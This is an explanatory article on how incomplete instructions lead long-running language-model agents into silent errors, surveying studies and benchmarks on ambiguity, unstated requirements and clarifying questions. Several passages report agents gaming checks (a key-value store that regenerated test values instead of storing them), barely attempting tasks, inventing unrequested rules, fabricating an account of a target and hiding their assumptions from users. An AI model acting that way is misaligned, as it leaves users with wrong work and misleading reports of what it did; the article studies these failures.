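# How gaps in instructions lead to errors when language models work alone on long tasks

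## Long tasks, unstated requirements and silent assumptions

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that can answer questions and write prose and computer code. An agent is a language model that uses tools to open files, run commands, query databases and read web pages over many steps, with each result feeding into the next action. Companies and researchers now give agents whole jobs, such as repairing a piece of software or preparing a report, which can take dozens or hundreds of actions with little supervision. Instructions for such long jobs rarely cover every decision, so the agent makes the remaining ones itself, often without mentioning them. Some of these decisions are wrong, and the finished product can look complete even though later work was based on them.

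### The quarterly report

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a user asks an agent for a quarterly report. The agent spends thirty actions building a table of calendar quarters before it becomes clear that the user meant fiscal quarters. One question at the second step would have avoided the wasted work.

Suppose a company's financial year begins on 1 April, so its first quarter runs from April to June, and someone asks an agent for the first-quarter sales report without giving dates. At step one the agent lists the tables in the sales database. At step two it writes a query with 1 January as the start date and 31 March as the end date. The database returns rows as usual. By step ten the agent has totals for each region, by step twenty it has growth rates and charts, and by step thirty it has written a paragraph explaining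 a dip in February. The figures are correct for January to March, but the report should have covered April to June.

A step is one round in which the model reasons, takes an action and receives a response from its environment. The trajectory is the full record of the steps. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and the harness together. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for managing servers and software releases, compared one model, Codex-5.1-mini, under two harnesses. Under its own Codex harness, 31.8% of runs included a question to the user, compared with 10.5% under OpenCode. Whether the company gets a question at step two therefore depends partly on software that the person who asked for the report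 may never have looked at.

The choice of dates at step two is a silent assumption, a choice that an agent makes to fill a gap without telling the user. If the agent had opened its report by stating that the figures cover January to March, the assumption would still have been wrong, but the user could have caught it in seconds.

It is less clear whether step two was also the first mistake of the run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines the first mistake as the earliest step that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. If step one had turned up a table of fiscal periods and the agent ignored it, using January to March was the first mistake. If nothing pointed to fiscal quarters, January to March was a reasonable reading, and any fault lay in going ahead without asking or stating the assumption. *TRAJDEBUG*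 (2026) instead defines a "critical error step" as the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failed run into a success. Step two meets that definition regardless of what the agent knew. Studies that count early errors can therefore classify the same silent assumption differently because their definitions differ.

After step two, the work drifts, meaning that it gradually departs from what the user wanted. The paragraph about February is further from the request than the dates were, since it explains something the user never asked about. Drift does not always start at one identifiable step. Rahman and colleagues found that in about 43% of the failed runs they studied, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point.

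The case also illustrates what researchers call the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves if the agent learns a missing fact before acting. If the agent learns at step two when the financial year starts, it can avoid getting nearly the whole report wrong. By step thirty, the totals, charts and commentary all depend on the wrong dates, and learning the start date mostly helps the agent identify what to discard. Gulati and colleagues call the share of past actions that depend on the missing fact "commitment", and in their model a late answer can save less as commitment grows. The same kind of confusion arose when they let GPT-5.2 question a simulated user during office tasks. One of its questions was whether to use the first quarter of fiscal year 2025 or of the calendar year.

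### Ambiguity, underspecification and true requirements

The request for a first-quarter report is both ambiguous and underspecified. It is ambiguous because "first quarter" could mean the first calendar quarter or the first fiscal quarter. It is underspecified because it leaves out information needed to do the task as intended, in this case when the company's financial year begins. An agent that knew the user meant the fiscal quarter would still have to find out which months it covers.

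Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, make much the same distinction. They call a request ambiguous if it has several valid interpretations, each of which could lead to a complete answer, and underspecified if it cannot succeed until someone supplies a missing fact. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, instead use "underspecification" for both and divide it into ambiguous and missing information.

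*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats a request as underspecified when its wording and the available context together don't determine which actions the user intends. The same request can therefore be clear in one setting and underspecified in another. For example, a request for a first-quarter report may need no further detail if the harness starts each run by loading a note on company conventions that includes the dates of the financial year.

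Both problems arise from a gap between stated and true requirements. Stated requirements are those the user put into the instructions. True requirements are what the work must satisfy to serve its purpose, whether or not anyone has written them down. The report had to cover April to June because its readers plan by the fiscal year, and this was true even before anyone noticed that the request didn't specify those months.

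People who write tests for agents also leave requirements unstated. Anthropic describes an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the automatic check looks in one particular place, an agent can do everything asked and still fail. Test writers can also fail to anticipate a solution. On a flight-booking test, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and so failed the test as written, although by Anthropic's account its solution served the user better.

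Huang and colleagues measured the effect of unstated requirements by deleting restrictions from instructions and still grading the work against those restrictions. Across five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, agents completed 77.5% of these tasks. This was about the same as with full instructions, so the completion rate did not reveal that every completed run had broken the unstated rules. The violations were partly a result of the study's design, because the researchers had placed forbidden tools within the agents' reach.

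Users often discover their requirements by reading an answer that misses them. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected questions that three junior researchers asked a research agent over two weeks, and examined those they rewrote after seeing the answer. In 176 of 203 rewrites, the final version contained information missing from the first. The sample covers only questions whose first answer disappointed, so the figure does not show how often requests in general leave something out.

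### Four kinds of missing information

Pu and colleagues sort missing information into four kinds, based on how agents failed on 33 tasks in a simulated software company.

| Kind | What the agent lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to deliver, or what counts as finished | The user wants data "suitable for spreadsheet analysis" and means a CSV file, a plain table; the agent produces JSON, a format meant for programs |
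| Constraint | A rule, threshold or limit on how to do the work | A budget report must give all figures in thousands, and the request omits this |
| Input | Which file, data source or system to use | The request mentions "the customer database" without naming the table that holds customer records |
| Context | Background knowledge, jargon or local convention | "Send the report to the team" leaves open which team, and whether by email or chat |

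The example of context comes from Pu and colleagues, and the other three come from Gulati and colleagues. In the input example, agents listed the tables, looked at the columns and eventually found the right one. Exploring took some time, but it supplied the missing information. Searching a database will not show that the user wants a CSV file, unless somebody recorded that preference there.

These kinds can overlap. The fiscal quarter could count as a constraint, since it limits the dates, or as context, since it is a company convention. Huang and colleagues use only three kinds. They count inputs as context, and they use "constraints" mainly to mean rules about which actions the agent may take, which data it may open and what it must leave untouched. A result about "missing constraints" in their work therefore concerns permissions, while in the work of Pu and colleagues it may concern a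 threshold or a date range.

### Three sources of error

Different failures can produce identical reports, so a wrong table alone doesn't show what caused the error. Suppose a user wants figures for April to June, the first quarter of their fiscal year, but the agent's report covers January to March. The user may have asked only for "the first quarter", and the agent guessed. Or the user may have written "fiscal quarter, April to June", and the agent entered the wrong dates anyway. Or the agent may have followed that instruction for the first twenty steps, then built the final table from calendar months because the instruction no longer guided its work.

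Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied agents built on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models and give an example of each:

- **A wrong guess about an open point.** A user asks for a list of "churned users", meaning customers who have left. The request does not define the term, so the agent counts everyone who has not logged in for thirty days, while the organisation uses another definition.
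- **A slip on a clear instruction.** A robot must put a block in the bowl whose colour does not match, and puts it in the one that does.
- **An instruction lost during the run.** A user tells a database agent never to touch the payments tables, and during a later clean-up the agent proposes deleting an index on them. The instruction was still in the text available to the model, but the agent overlooked it. In other runs the harness had cut earlier messages to save space, so the information was no longer there at all.

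The instructions and the trajectory together usually show which of the three occurred. If the instructions, read with the context the agent had, leave the point open, the error began as a guess. If they settle it, the next step is to check whether earlier steps followed them. Each kind of error needs a different remedy. A more precise request prevents the wrong guess about churned users but doesn't help the robot, whose instruction was already precise. Repeating the rule about the payments tables late in the run might have helped the database agent, but that remedy is useless to a user who never thought of the rule.

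Published counts of failures do not always separate these sources. Wang and colleagues count both an undefined term and a misapplied instruction as "instruction" errors. Rahman and colleagues use separate categories for misreading the goal, ignoring a constraint and losing earlier context. They also defined a category for agents that guess wrongly about an ambiguous instruction when they should have asked, but an AI judge assigned none of 6,967 mistakes from software and command-line tasks to it.

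That zero is weak evidence that bad guesses are rare. The tasks came from established benchmarks, whose designers generally try to make each task solvable as written, so there were probably few gaps to guess about. The definition of a mistake also excludes choices that were reasonable given the available evidence, and many silent assumptions fit that description. Two AI judges also agreed only weakly on the finest categories, so some wrong guesses may have been labeled "false assumption" instead.

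### Why these errors are hard to notice

Each choice is plausible on its own. January to March is the usual meaning of "first quarter", and thirty days without a login is a sensible definition of a lost customer. A reviewer going through the trajectory step by step would have no reason to question step two unless they already knew how the company divides its year.

These errors don't cause a crash, either. A database rejects a badly formed query but accepts a well-formed query for the wrong months. Rahman and colleagues call a failure silent when an unsuccessful run ends on a step that is itself correct. About 84% of the failed runs they studied were silent. The share was 71% in software repair, where failing tests often expose a problem, and 88% in command-line work. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports a lower share with a different measure. Of 60 trajectories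 of a coding agent, 36 showed an explicit sign of failure after the agent's first edit. In the other 24, the agent failed silently, usually by submitting a repair that did not fix the problem. The step that decided the outcome came at a median of 27% of the way through. Both shares include failures from all causes. Failures caused by gaps in the instructions are probably silent even more often, because tests can check only the requirements that someone thought to write down.

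The user sees the end product and whatever the agent reports about it. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A user can look up a reservation, but may have no similar way to check for a silent assumption. Wen and colleagues took a question about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil removal, and left out the mention of the operation. The research agent DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across their tests, most runs showed no sign that the agent had detected a gap, and the cited sources supported the text about as well as before, so checking the references would not have revealed the problem.

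Test scores can also hide the problem. An agent may guess differently each time, so researchers usually run a task more than once. A common measure, pass@3, is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three independent attempts. If the user wanted fiscal quarters and the agent uses calendar quarters in two runs and fiscal quarters in the third, the task still counts as solved. An agent that succeeds three times in four on every task would score about 98% on pass@3, but it would get all three attempts right only about 42% of the time, and a user who gets one attempt would have a 75% chance of a correct result.

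Software can read the trajectories that users do not. A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a step or a finished run is correct. A monitor reads the trajectory during the run and can raise an alarm or pause the agent. Either could catch an agent that ignored a written instruction to use fiscal quarters. If the instruction was never written, a verifier that sees only the request and the trajectory has no more information than the agent had at step two. It may be able to flag that the agent chose the dates itself, but someone who knows the company's financial year must check whether the dates were right.

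## Writing the instructions, and why they stay incomplete

Someone who wants the first-quarter sales report done properly can write much more than one line. A fuller request might read:

> Write the sales report for the first fiscal quarter, April to June. It should be at most five pages, with one table of totals by region, in thousands of dollars. Take the figures from the closed-orders table, not from the dashboard. Do not change anything in the database or in earlier reports. If two sources disagree, use the finance team's figure and list the disagreement at the top of the report. If the figures for a whole region are missing, stop and ask me.

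The request specifies the deliverable and its limits, so the agent can tell when it has finished. It also specifies the source, so the agent doesn't have to choose between two sets of figures that both look right. It states what must not change, because an agent that can read a database can often damage it too. The last two sentences tell the agent what to do about points the request doesn't cover, so that it lists some of the assumptions it would otherwise make silently, and the user can check them in a minute.

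Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, also recommend prototypes, boundary cases, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable results. This advice comes from established software practice, not an experiment. For the sales report, a prototype could be the page for one region, which the user reads before the agent writes the rest. A boundary case could be an order that a customer placed on 30 June and returned on 3 July, because the user would need to choose a rule about returns to decide which period it belongs in. A copy of a good earlier report would show the agent a layout and level of detail that are tedious to describe.

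Even this request leaves out which exchange rate to use for foreign sales and how to treat a region that the company split in May. Two more sentences would settle those points, but the instructions would still have gaps. Users discover some of their requirements only when the work meets real cases, and circumstances combine in more ways than a list can cover. Models also follow long lists of instructions less reliably than short ones.

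### First instructions in real coding sessions

Evidence on how often people leave something out comes mainly from software development. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects. The developers were early adopters who had agreed to have their sessions logged, and about 69% of the data came from a single agent, Claude Code. Some were "vague requesters", who left much unsaid and let the agent decide. "Expert nitpickers", who kept a stable goal and corrected the agent's work in detail, were more common. Users objected to the agent's output in 45.7% of turns, though they had many reasons besides gaps in their own instructions.

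*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions, which averaged 17 user messages each. In 56% of the sessions, human annotators judged that the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. They then identified the later messages in those sessions that added or changed a requirement, and judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of these before the user wrote them.

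Liu and colleagues describe these additions as inferable "from the project", but the annotators counted anything that had appeared before the user spoke, including error messages and the results of the agent's own work. An agent reading the project at its first step would have had less information. The 56% figure is also limited because these developers were at their keyboards and could add a requirement whenever they liked, so they had little reason to write a complete first message. Someone leaving an agent to work overnight would probably write more at the start, but couldn't correct it along the way.

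### Why users cannot list everything beforehand

Krentsel and colleagues call the difference between true and stated requirements the "requirement gap". It can come from an omission, an ambiguous phrase, a conflict between two requirements, or a change in what people want. Formal verification does not close the gap, because a mathematical proof can show that a program meets its written requirements but not that those requirements are the right ones.

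People often recognise a bad result more easily than they can state the rule it breaks. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, an agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent delivered a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test. However, the test values followed a predictable pattern, and the agent's program regenerated them on demand instead of storing them. The requirements did not say that the store had to keep whatever values its users supplied, which seems too obvious to write down.

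Sometimes the user misunderstands the problem. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an online checkout keeps timing out, and its owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice. Asking the owner to write more carefully would not have helped, because the owner did not know what the logs contained.

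Other requirements take shape only when a real case forces a decision. A company might let an agent process refunds and realise that large ones need human approval only after the agent has paid out its first four-figure sum. Reading sample outputs beforehand is a slow way to find such requirements. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, calculated how slow. Let *p* be the chance that one output reveals the missing requirement. It is the product of three chances: that the requirement applies to the case, that the output violates it, and that the reader notices. If the outputs are independent, the number a person must read to find the requirement with probability *s* is

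*N* = log(1 − *s*) / log(1 − *p*)

Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of cases, the model violates it in half of those, and the reader always notices. Then *p*, the chance that one output reveals the requirement to the reader, is 0.1, and the reader needs 29 outputs for a 95% chance of finding it. If the reader notices only half the violations, they need 59. Someone who commissions a single long report sees only one output, so they would probably miss the requirement.

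The number of possible cases also makes it hard to write complete instructions. Krentsel and colleagues accept that people can do it for a narrow enough task, and give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and one formula gives the right answer for all of them. But the formula covers only the arithmetic, so power consumption and behaviour in the heat would need their own requirements.

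Office work rarely has such a formula. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an order, such as whether the customer returned it or paid in a foreign currency, allow more than a million combinations. General rules cover many combinations at once, but they can conflict. Yang and colleagues tested requirements in pairs and found clear conflicts in about 11% of the pairs, meaning that stating one requirement lowered compliance with the other by more than 5%. For instance, asking for a code explanation that a beginner could follow made models less likely to describe how the code handles errors.

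Early research on ambiguity used much smaller problems. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) introduced AmbiBench, a set of tests in which people and models had to work out which of two tasks was intended. The paper notes that real requests may allow any number of tasks, even infinitely many.

### What happened when requirements went unstated

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of leaving requirements out of prompts, using models that were current in early 2025. The models gave travel advice, wrote product descriptions and explained computer code. For each of these three tasks, the researchers assembled 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, a language model's brainstorming and an analysis of weaker models' mistakes. Human annotators helped to select the important ones. Each prompt in the main experiment stated ten of a task's 20 requirements, rotated so that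 every requirement appeared equally often. A small program or an AI judge then checked each answer against all 20. A human reviewer agreed with 95.6% of a sample of 1,095 judgments.

When a prompt did not state a requirement, compliance with it fell by an average of 22.6% across GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini, and by 93.1% in the worst case. In 41.1% of cases, however, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which Yang and colleagues counted as guessing it.

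Models were good at guessing conventions that apply almost everywhere. They guessed 70.7% of the requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional requirements, which apply only in certain cases. One conditional requirement is to warn a traveller about weather that could rule out an activity on their dates. Developers had often written down what the models would have done anyway. Models guessed 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts, and only 14.3% of the requirements in those prompts were conditional.

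A model that guessed an unstated requirement correctly could still miss it after the prompt or the model changed. Compliance with unstated requirements varied more than twice as much between prompts as compliance with stated ones. To study model updates, Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Updates reduced compliance with unstated requirements by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After GPT-4o was updated from its May 2024 version to its August 2024 version, it was 48% less likely to make its text easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask it to.

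Two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, gave similar results. Models met 83.6% of stated requirements and 59.5% of unstated ones. The guessing rate was lower, at 25.1% compared with 41.1%, so it depends partly on the choice of tasks. All the main experiments used single answers rather than long runs. An agent with files to search has more chances to find missing requirements, but it also makes more decisions that depend on such requirements.

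### What happened when prompts stated everything

Writing every known requirement into a prompt can make models less reliable at following each one. Yang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. When a prompt stated one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 in the same prompt, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Some of the losses came from conflicts between requirements, but others did not. GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

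A user usually wants an answer that meets all the requirements at once. With an average of 85% per requirement, fewer than one answer in twenty would meet all 19 if failures were independent. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested this compounding on 15 newer models, with up to 12 constraints on a short text. Failures were nearly independent, so even small error rates compounded. The chance of meeting every constraint fell below half at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, six for Claude Opus 4.7, and three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. Asking the model to plan first did not help, and letting it correct itself or try five times delayed this drop by only one or two constraints.

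Many of Vasileva's constraints are puzzles, such as avoiding a particular letter, and the models failed about 30% of them even when given only one. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) used easier rules, most of which required a short essay to include or avoid certain words. The table gives the share of essays that broke no rules.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
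| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

Eliav also wrote the same rules as bullet points, plain text, prose and a table, and no format reliably helped. Studies disagree about the effect of order, so moving the important rules to the top is not a dependable fix. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that most models followed constraints near the start of a list more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better on later ones. Vasileva shuffled the order and found almost no effect.

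Models have also struggled with real instructions for agents, which are less artificial than lists of forbidden words. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier tests, including AgentIF, which took its instructions from working agent applications. The best model followed an instruction in full less than 30% of the time. How much this matters depends on which part the model misses, because an overlong paragraph is only a nuisance, while changing a database despite a ban could be disastrous.

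Yang and colleagues therefore tried putting fewer requirements in the prompt. They used an automatic search to choose which to include, and it tended to drop the ones that models met by default. Compliance with the full set rose by 3.8% on average, and the prompts became 41 to 45% shorter. For someone writing instructions by hand, this suggests focusing on exceptions, local conventions and prohibitions rather than general good style. The requirements left out still belong on the checklist for the finished work, since a model can stop meeting them by default after an update.

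### What fills the gaps in human contracts

Economists and legal scholars have studied how people hire others under incomplete instructions, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their findings to AI. Nobody can write a complete contract, which would set out what the hired person receives for every action in every possible situation. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People cannot foresee every situation, thinking through unlikely ones takes too much effort, and a court could not verify whether some terms had been met. The parties may also leave a term open on purpose, planning to renegotiate when they know more.

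Short contracts work because institutions outside them supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. A vase stands in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks around it. If the worker broke it, a court might award damages, the employer might dismiss the worker, other employers might hear of it, and the worker would probably feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they sign, so they can predict roughly how the gaps will be filled.

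A robot trained only to maximise a score for moving boxes has no such background and will knock over the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems would need to learn to predict what a community would judge to be wrong. A fixed set of norms would not be enough, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, nobody may care about the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred. They presented learning to make such predictions as a research aim, and no existing system could do it.

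Their argument was about scores used in training, and it applies only partly to written instructions. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and would probably avoid the vase without being told. Its training supplies many of the terms that a human worker gets from shared norms, which may partly explain the high guessing rates for common conventions in the study by Yang and colleagues. Project files and the harness can supply local rules, and the user's corrections serve as a kind of renegotiation.

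These substitutes are weaker than what stands behind a contract. There is no equivalent of a court to settle disputed terms by rules that both sides could have consulted beforehand. The model does not pay for the vase, so the user bears the loss from a wrong guess. An update can also change the model's default habits without the user ever hearing about it. And general norms do not include the dates of a particular company's financial year. A new employee would learn those from colleagues within weeks, but an agent that starts each task afresh can use them only if someone has put them where it will look.

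### Whether stronger models will infer what is meant

One could argue that gaps in instructions will matter less as models improve, because a sufficiently capable model would work out the user's purpose from a short request, just as a good assistant does not need a page of rules.

The reply is clearly persuasive about the problem of long lists. In Vasileva's tests, GPT-5.2 had less than a 50% chance of meeting every constraint once there were two, while the later GPT-5.5 didn't fall below 50% until there were seven. Models that are better at inference would also need shorter lists. Better inference helps with combinations of circumstances too, because a model that understands why a rule exists can apply it to cases the rule's author never imagined.

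For requirements that users do not know about, the reply works only where the agent can get at the evidence. A stronger model could read the payment logs and notice the double charges. The annotators judged that about half of the useful additions in the SWE-chat sessions were of this kind. Models do not always use the evidence available to them, however. In tests by Liu and colleagues where the project contained all the missing requirements, the success rates of eight leading models of 2026 still fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the models received only a partial instruction. The other half of the additions depended on something that the annotators could not find in the earlier record. A more capable model might find clues that they missed, but it cannot look up a preference that nobody has recorded.

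The reply is weakest for requirements that people settle only when they see a real case. Before the first large refund, the company has no policy on large refunds for the model to infer. The model can predict what the managers would decide and may often be right. But Krentsel and colleagues point out that a predictor can match every past decision and still be wrong about a new kind of case.

A model that fills more gaps also has more opportunities to invent requirements. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that silently drops duplicate refund requests, a sensible-looking rule that nobody asked for. If requests from two customers merely look alike, one customer never gets a refund, and nothing in the written instructions would lead a reviewer to check.

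## How a model fills the gaps

Suppose the agent writing the sales report reaches the region that the company split in May. The request is for totals by region and doesn't mention the split. The agent could follow the words literally by printing a row for every region name in the table, so that the old region's sales stop in April and those of two new regions start in May. It could take the most common reading, that "region" means the regions as they are now, and reassign the April orders by customer address. It could invent a rule, such as dividing April's sales equally between the new regions. Or it could look for evidence, such as the report from the last time the company split a region, and copy what the finance team did.

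Looking for evidence is often the best of these, but it takes time and the evidence may not exist. In tests by Huang and colleagues, runs with unclear or missing context used about 174,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), compared with 107,000 when the instructions were complete. The agents probably used some of the extra tokens to find and compare possible data sources. They still succeeded in only about 24% of these runs, versus 76.5% with complete instructions.

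Whichever choice the agent makes, a note under the table would let the user check it. *AgentHabit* (2026), a classification of how agents behave on everyday tasks, therefore separates agents that flag their assumptions from agents that treat unsupported information as established. It has another category for agents that skip, without explanation, the part of the work that depends on the missing fact. A report with no row for the split region would belong there.

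### Silent guesses

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) describes three ways in which coding agents fail to clear up gaps in short programming problems that GPT-4o had rewritten to be vague or incomplete. In "assumptive generation", or silent failure, the agent writes code for the most likely reading. For example, when asked to "clean up" data, it deletes every row with a missing value. With "hallucinated constraints", the agent makes up a condition, such as that the data is already sorted, and writes code that relies on it. The third failure is to ask a question too general to help, such as whether the user can provide more details.

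One of Li and colleagues' problems asked for a program to "organize" a list of items by ID. GPT-5-Coder asked whether this meant sorting, and in which direction. CodeLlama-70B, a much weaker model, sorted the list in ascending order without comment. Li and colleagues count that as a failure, although most people would want ascending order and the original problem did not name a direction either. Because guesses like this are often right, the wrong ones are harder to spot.

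In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) tested what data-science agents do when a guess has no such support. They gave the agents ambiguous tasks that nothing in the files could clarify. One original task was to predict how many bicycles people would rent, which the data recorded in a column called "count". The researchers renamed this column "val_1" and added a decoy, "val_2", with the same distribution of values. They adjusted the decoy to be about as easy to predict from the other columns as "val_1", and changed the request to "predict value".

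Across 51 tasks of this kind, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced a working prediction of the wrong target in 39 to 63% of runs. Frequent errors were inevitable because the researchers had designed the columns to be equally plausible. More importantly, at most 4% of final answers told the user about the choice in a way that let them overrule it, even though some agents had noted the ambiguity while working. On the bicycle task, one agent made up an account of what the target consisted of. When the agents could ask a truthful helper one question, the share of wrong targets fell to between 2 and 24%, so most of the errors came from the missing information.

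Another 61 tasks hid how the predictions would be scored. In one, agents had to recognise cacti in aerial photographs without knowing whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no labels. In 5 to 18% of runs, depending on the model, the agent built a serious solution for the wrong measure. In another 8 to 49%, it barely attempted the task, for example by submitting the same prediction for every case, which Stoisser and colleagues call "abdication". For four of the five models, abdication was about as common even after the helper had answered a question, so the missing measure was probably not the main cause.

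### LHAW: removing information on purpose

LHAW, which Pu and colleagues at Scale AI released in February 2026, covers a wider range of gaps. It turns complete instructions into incomplete ones in three phases. In one of the source tasks, an agent in a simulated software company must format a spreadsheet by colouring the header cells sky blue, with the exact colour code #87CEEB, and centring every value horizontally.

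**Extracting segments.** A language model picks out the separate pieces of information in the request, such as the file name, the colour code and the alignment. It gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used a wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. The pieces are then ranked by

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

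A required output file name that appears nowhere else has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

The model then rewrites the request in one of three ways. It can delete a piece, so that the agent is told to change the header colour but not which colour to use. It can replace the piece with vague words, such as "a specific shade of blue", or with a generic phrase, such as "an appropriate color". The published test set uses only deletion and removes one or two pieces at a time.

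**Sorting the rewritten tasks.** Pu and colleagues had agents attempt each rewritten task several times and compared how the attempts ended. If every attempt failed in the same way, an AI judge checked whether the deletion had created a different but valid task. For instance, deleting the age limits from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves a valid request for all users. The researchers discarded such cases and sorted the rest into three classes. The table shows how Claude Opus 4.5 did on each class in MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require an agent to choose among many outside tools.

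| Class | What happened in the sorting trials | Variants | Pass@3 of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every attempt failed | 50 | 14% |
| Divergent | At least one attempt succeeded, but the attempts ended differently | 30 | 73% |
| Benign | Every attempt reached the same successful end | 20 | 90% |

When tasks on MCP-Atlas had gaps and the models had no user to ask, Claude Opus 4.5's overall score fell from 100% to 47%, GPT-5.2's to 42% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 46%, both also from 100%. These are pass@3 figures, so the success rate on a single attempt would be lower. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60.5% of tasks with one gap and 38.7% with two. Agents that could question a simulated user recovered part of the loss.

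In SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real software, the average across models fell less, from 91% to 73%. The existing code may have supplied some of the missing information, although this set also had fewer outcome-critical variants (31 out of 100). All four models tested on it did worst when information about the goal of the repair was missing.

None of these falls estimates the harm done by ordinary gaps, because the researchers selected both the tasks and the variants by how models had performed. They kept an MCP-Atlas task only if GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved it at least once in three attempts, which is why all three start at exactly 100%. They then chose variants to reach a fixed mix of 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign. The overall score depends directly on that mix:

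0.5 × 14% + 0.3 × 73% + 0.2 × 90% ≈ 47%

With 20 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 50 benign variants, the same model would have scored about 70%. Nobody knows which mix is closer to the gaps that people leave. LHAW also favours pieces that are very important and hard to guess, whereas *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often leave out what seems obvious. An agent can easily fill some of those gaps, but others, like the dates of a company's financial year, are obvious only to people who work there.

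### Vague wording and missing wording

A vague phrase can lead to more failures than leaving the detail out, even though it gives the model more information. Pu and colleagues compared the three ways of rewriting on about 230 variants from the simulated company. Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of them after deletion, 27.5% with generic phrases and 19.2% with vague ones. Pu and colleagues' explanation, which they did not test separately, is that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to assume confidently that it knows which file, while a complete omission is easier to notice. The comparison covered one model on one set of tasks.

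Huang and colleagues found the opposite with newer models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4. Agents succeeded in 25.0% of runs when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing. They succeeded in 27.8% of runs when the context was ambiguous and 19.4% when it was missing. But agents that stopped to ask a question received no answer, so many of them left the work unfinished. To estimate what would have happened with an answer, Huang and colleagues replaced each run that contained a question with the average result for the same agent and task under complete instructions. By this estimate, agents would have succeeded more often with a missing goal (36.6%) than with an ambiguous one (31.6%), but still less often with missing context (29.1%) than with ambiguous context (34.4%).

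The estimate for goals fits the idea that agents notice an omission more readily than a vague term. Li and colleagues also found vague terms slightly more harmful, but they tested the much older GPT-4o on short programming problems. GPT-4o solved 6.7% of problems with vague terms, about 10% of those with a missing goal or condition, and 89% once the requirements were clear.

Vague wording can sometimes do more harm than leaving the detail out. A user who has not decided on a colour may do better to write "I haven't chosen the colour" than "use a suitable blue", which hides the gap because it looks like an instruction the agent can carry out.

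### TiGanEval: gaps that the agent could fill

When LHAW deletes a colour code, the agent may be unable to find it. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published TiGanEval, a test set in which the agent can always find what the instructions leave out. It includes the checkout whose owner asks for a retry module.

One true requirement in that task is that the checkout charges each order exactly once, which an agent can infer from the payment records. If the agent just adds retries, another language model playing the owner complains about the double charges, and the agent can submit a new version. The owner describes only what went wrong and does not know the full list of requirements.

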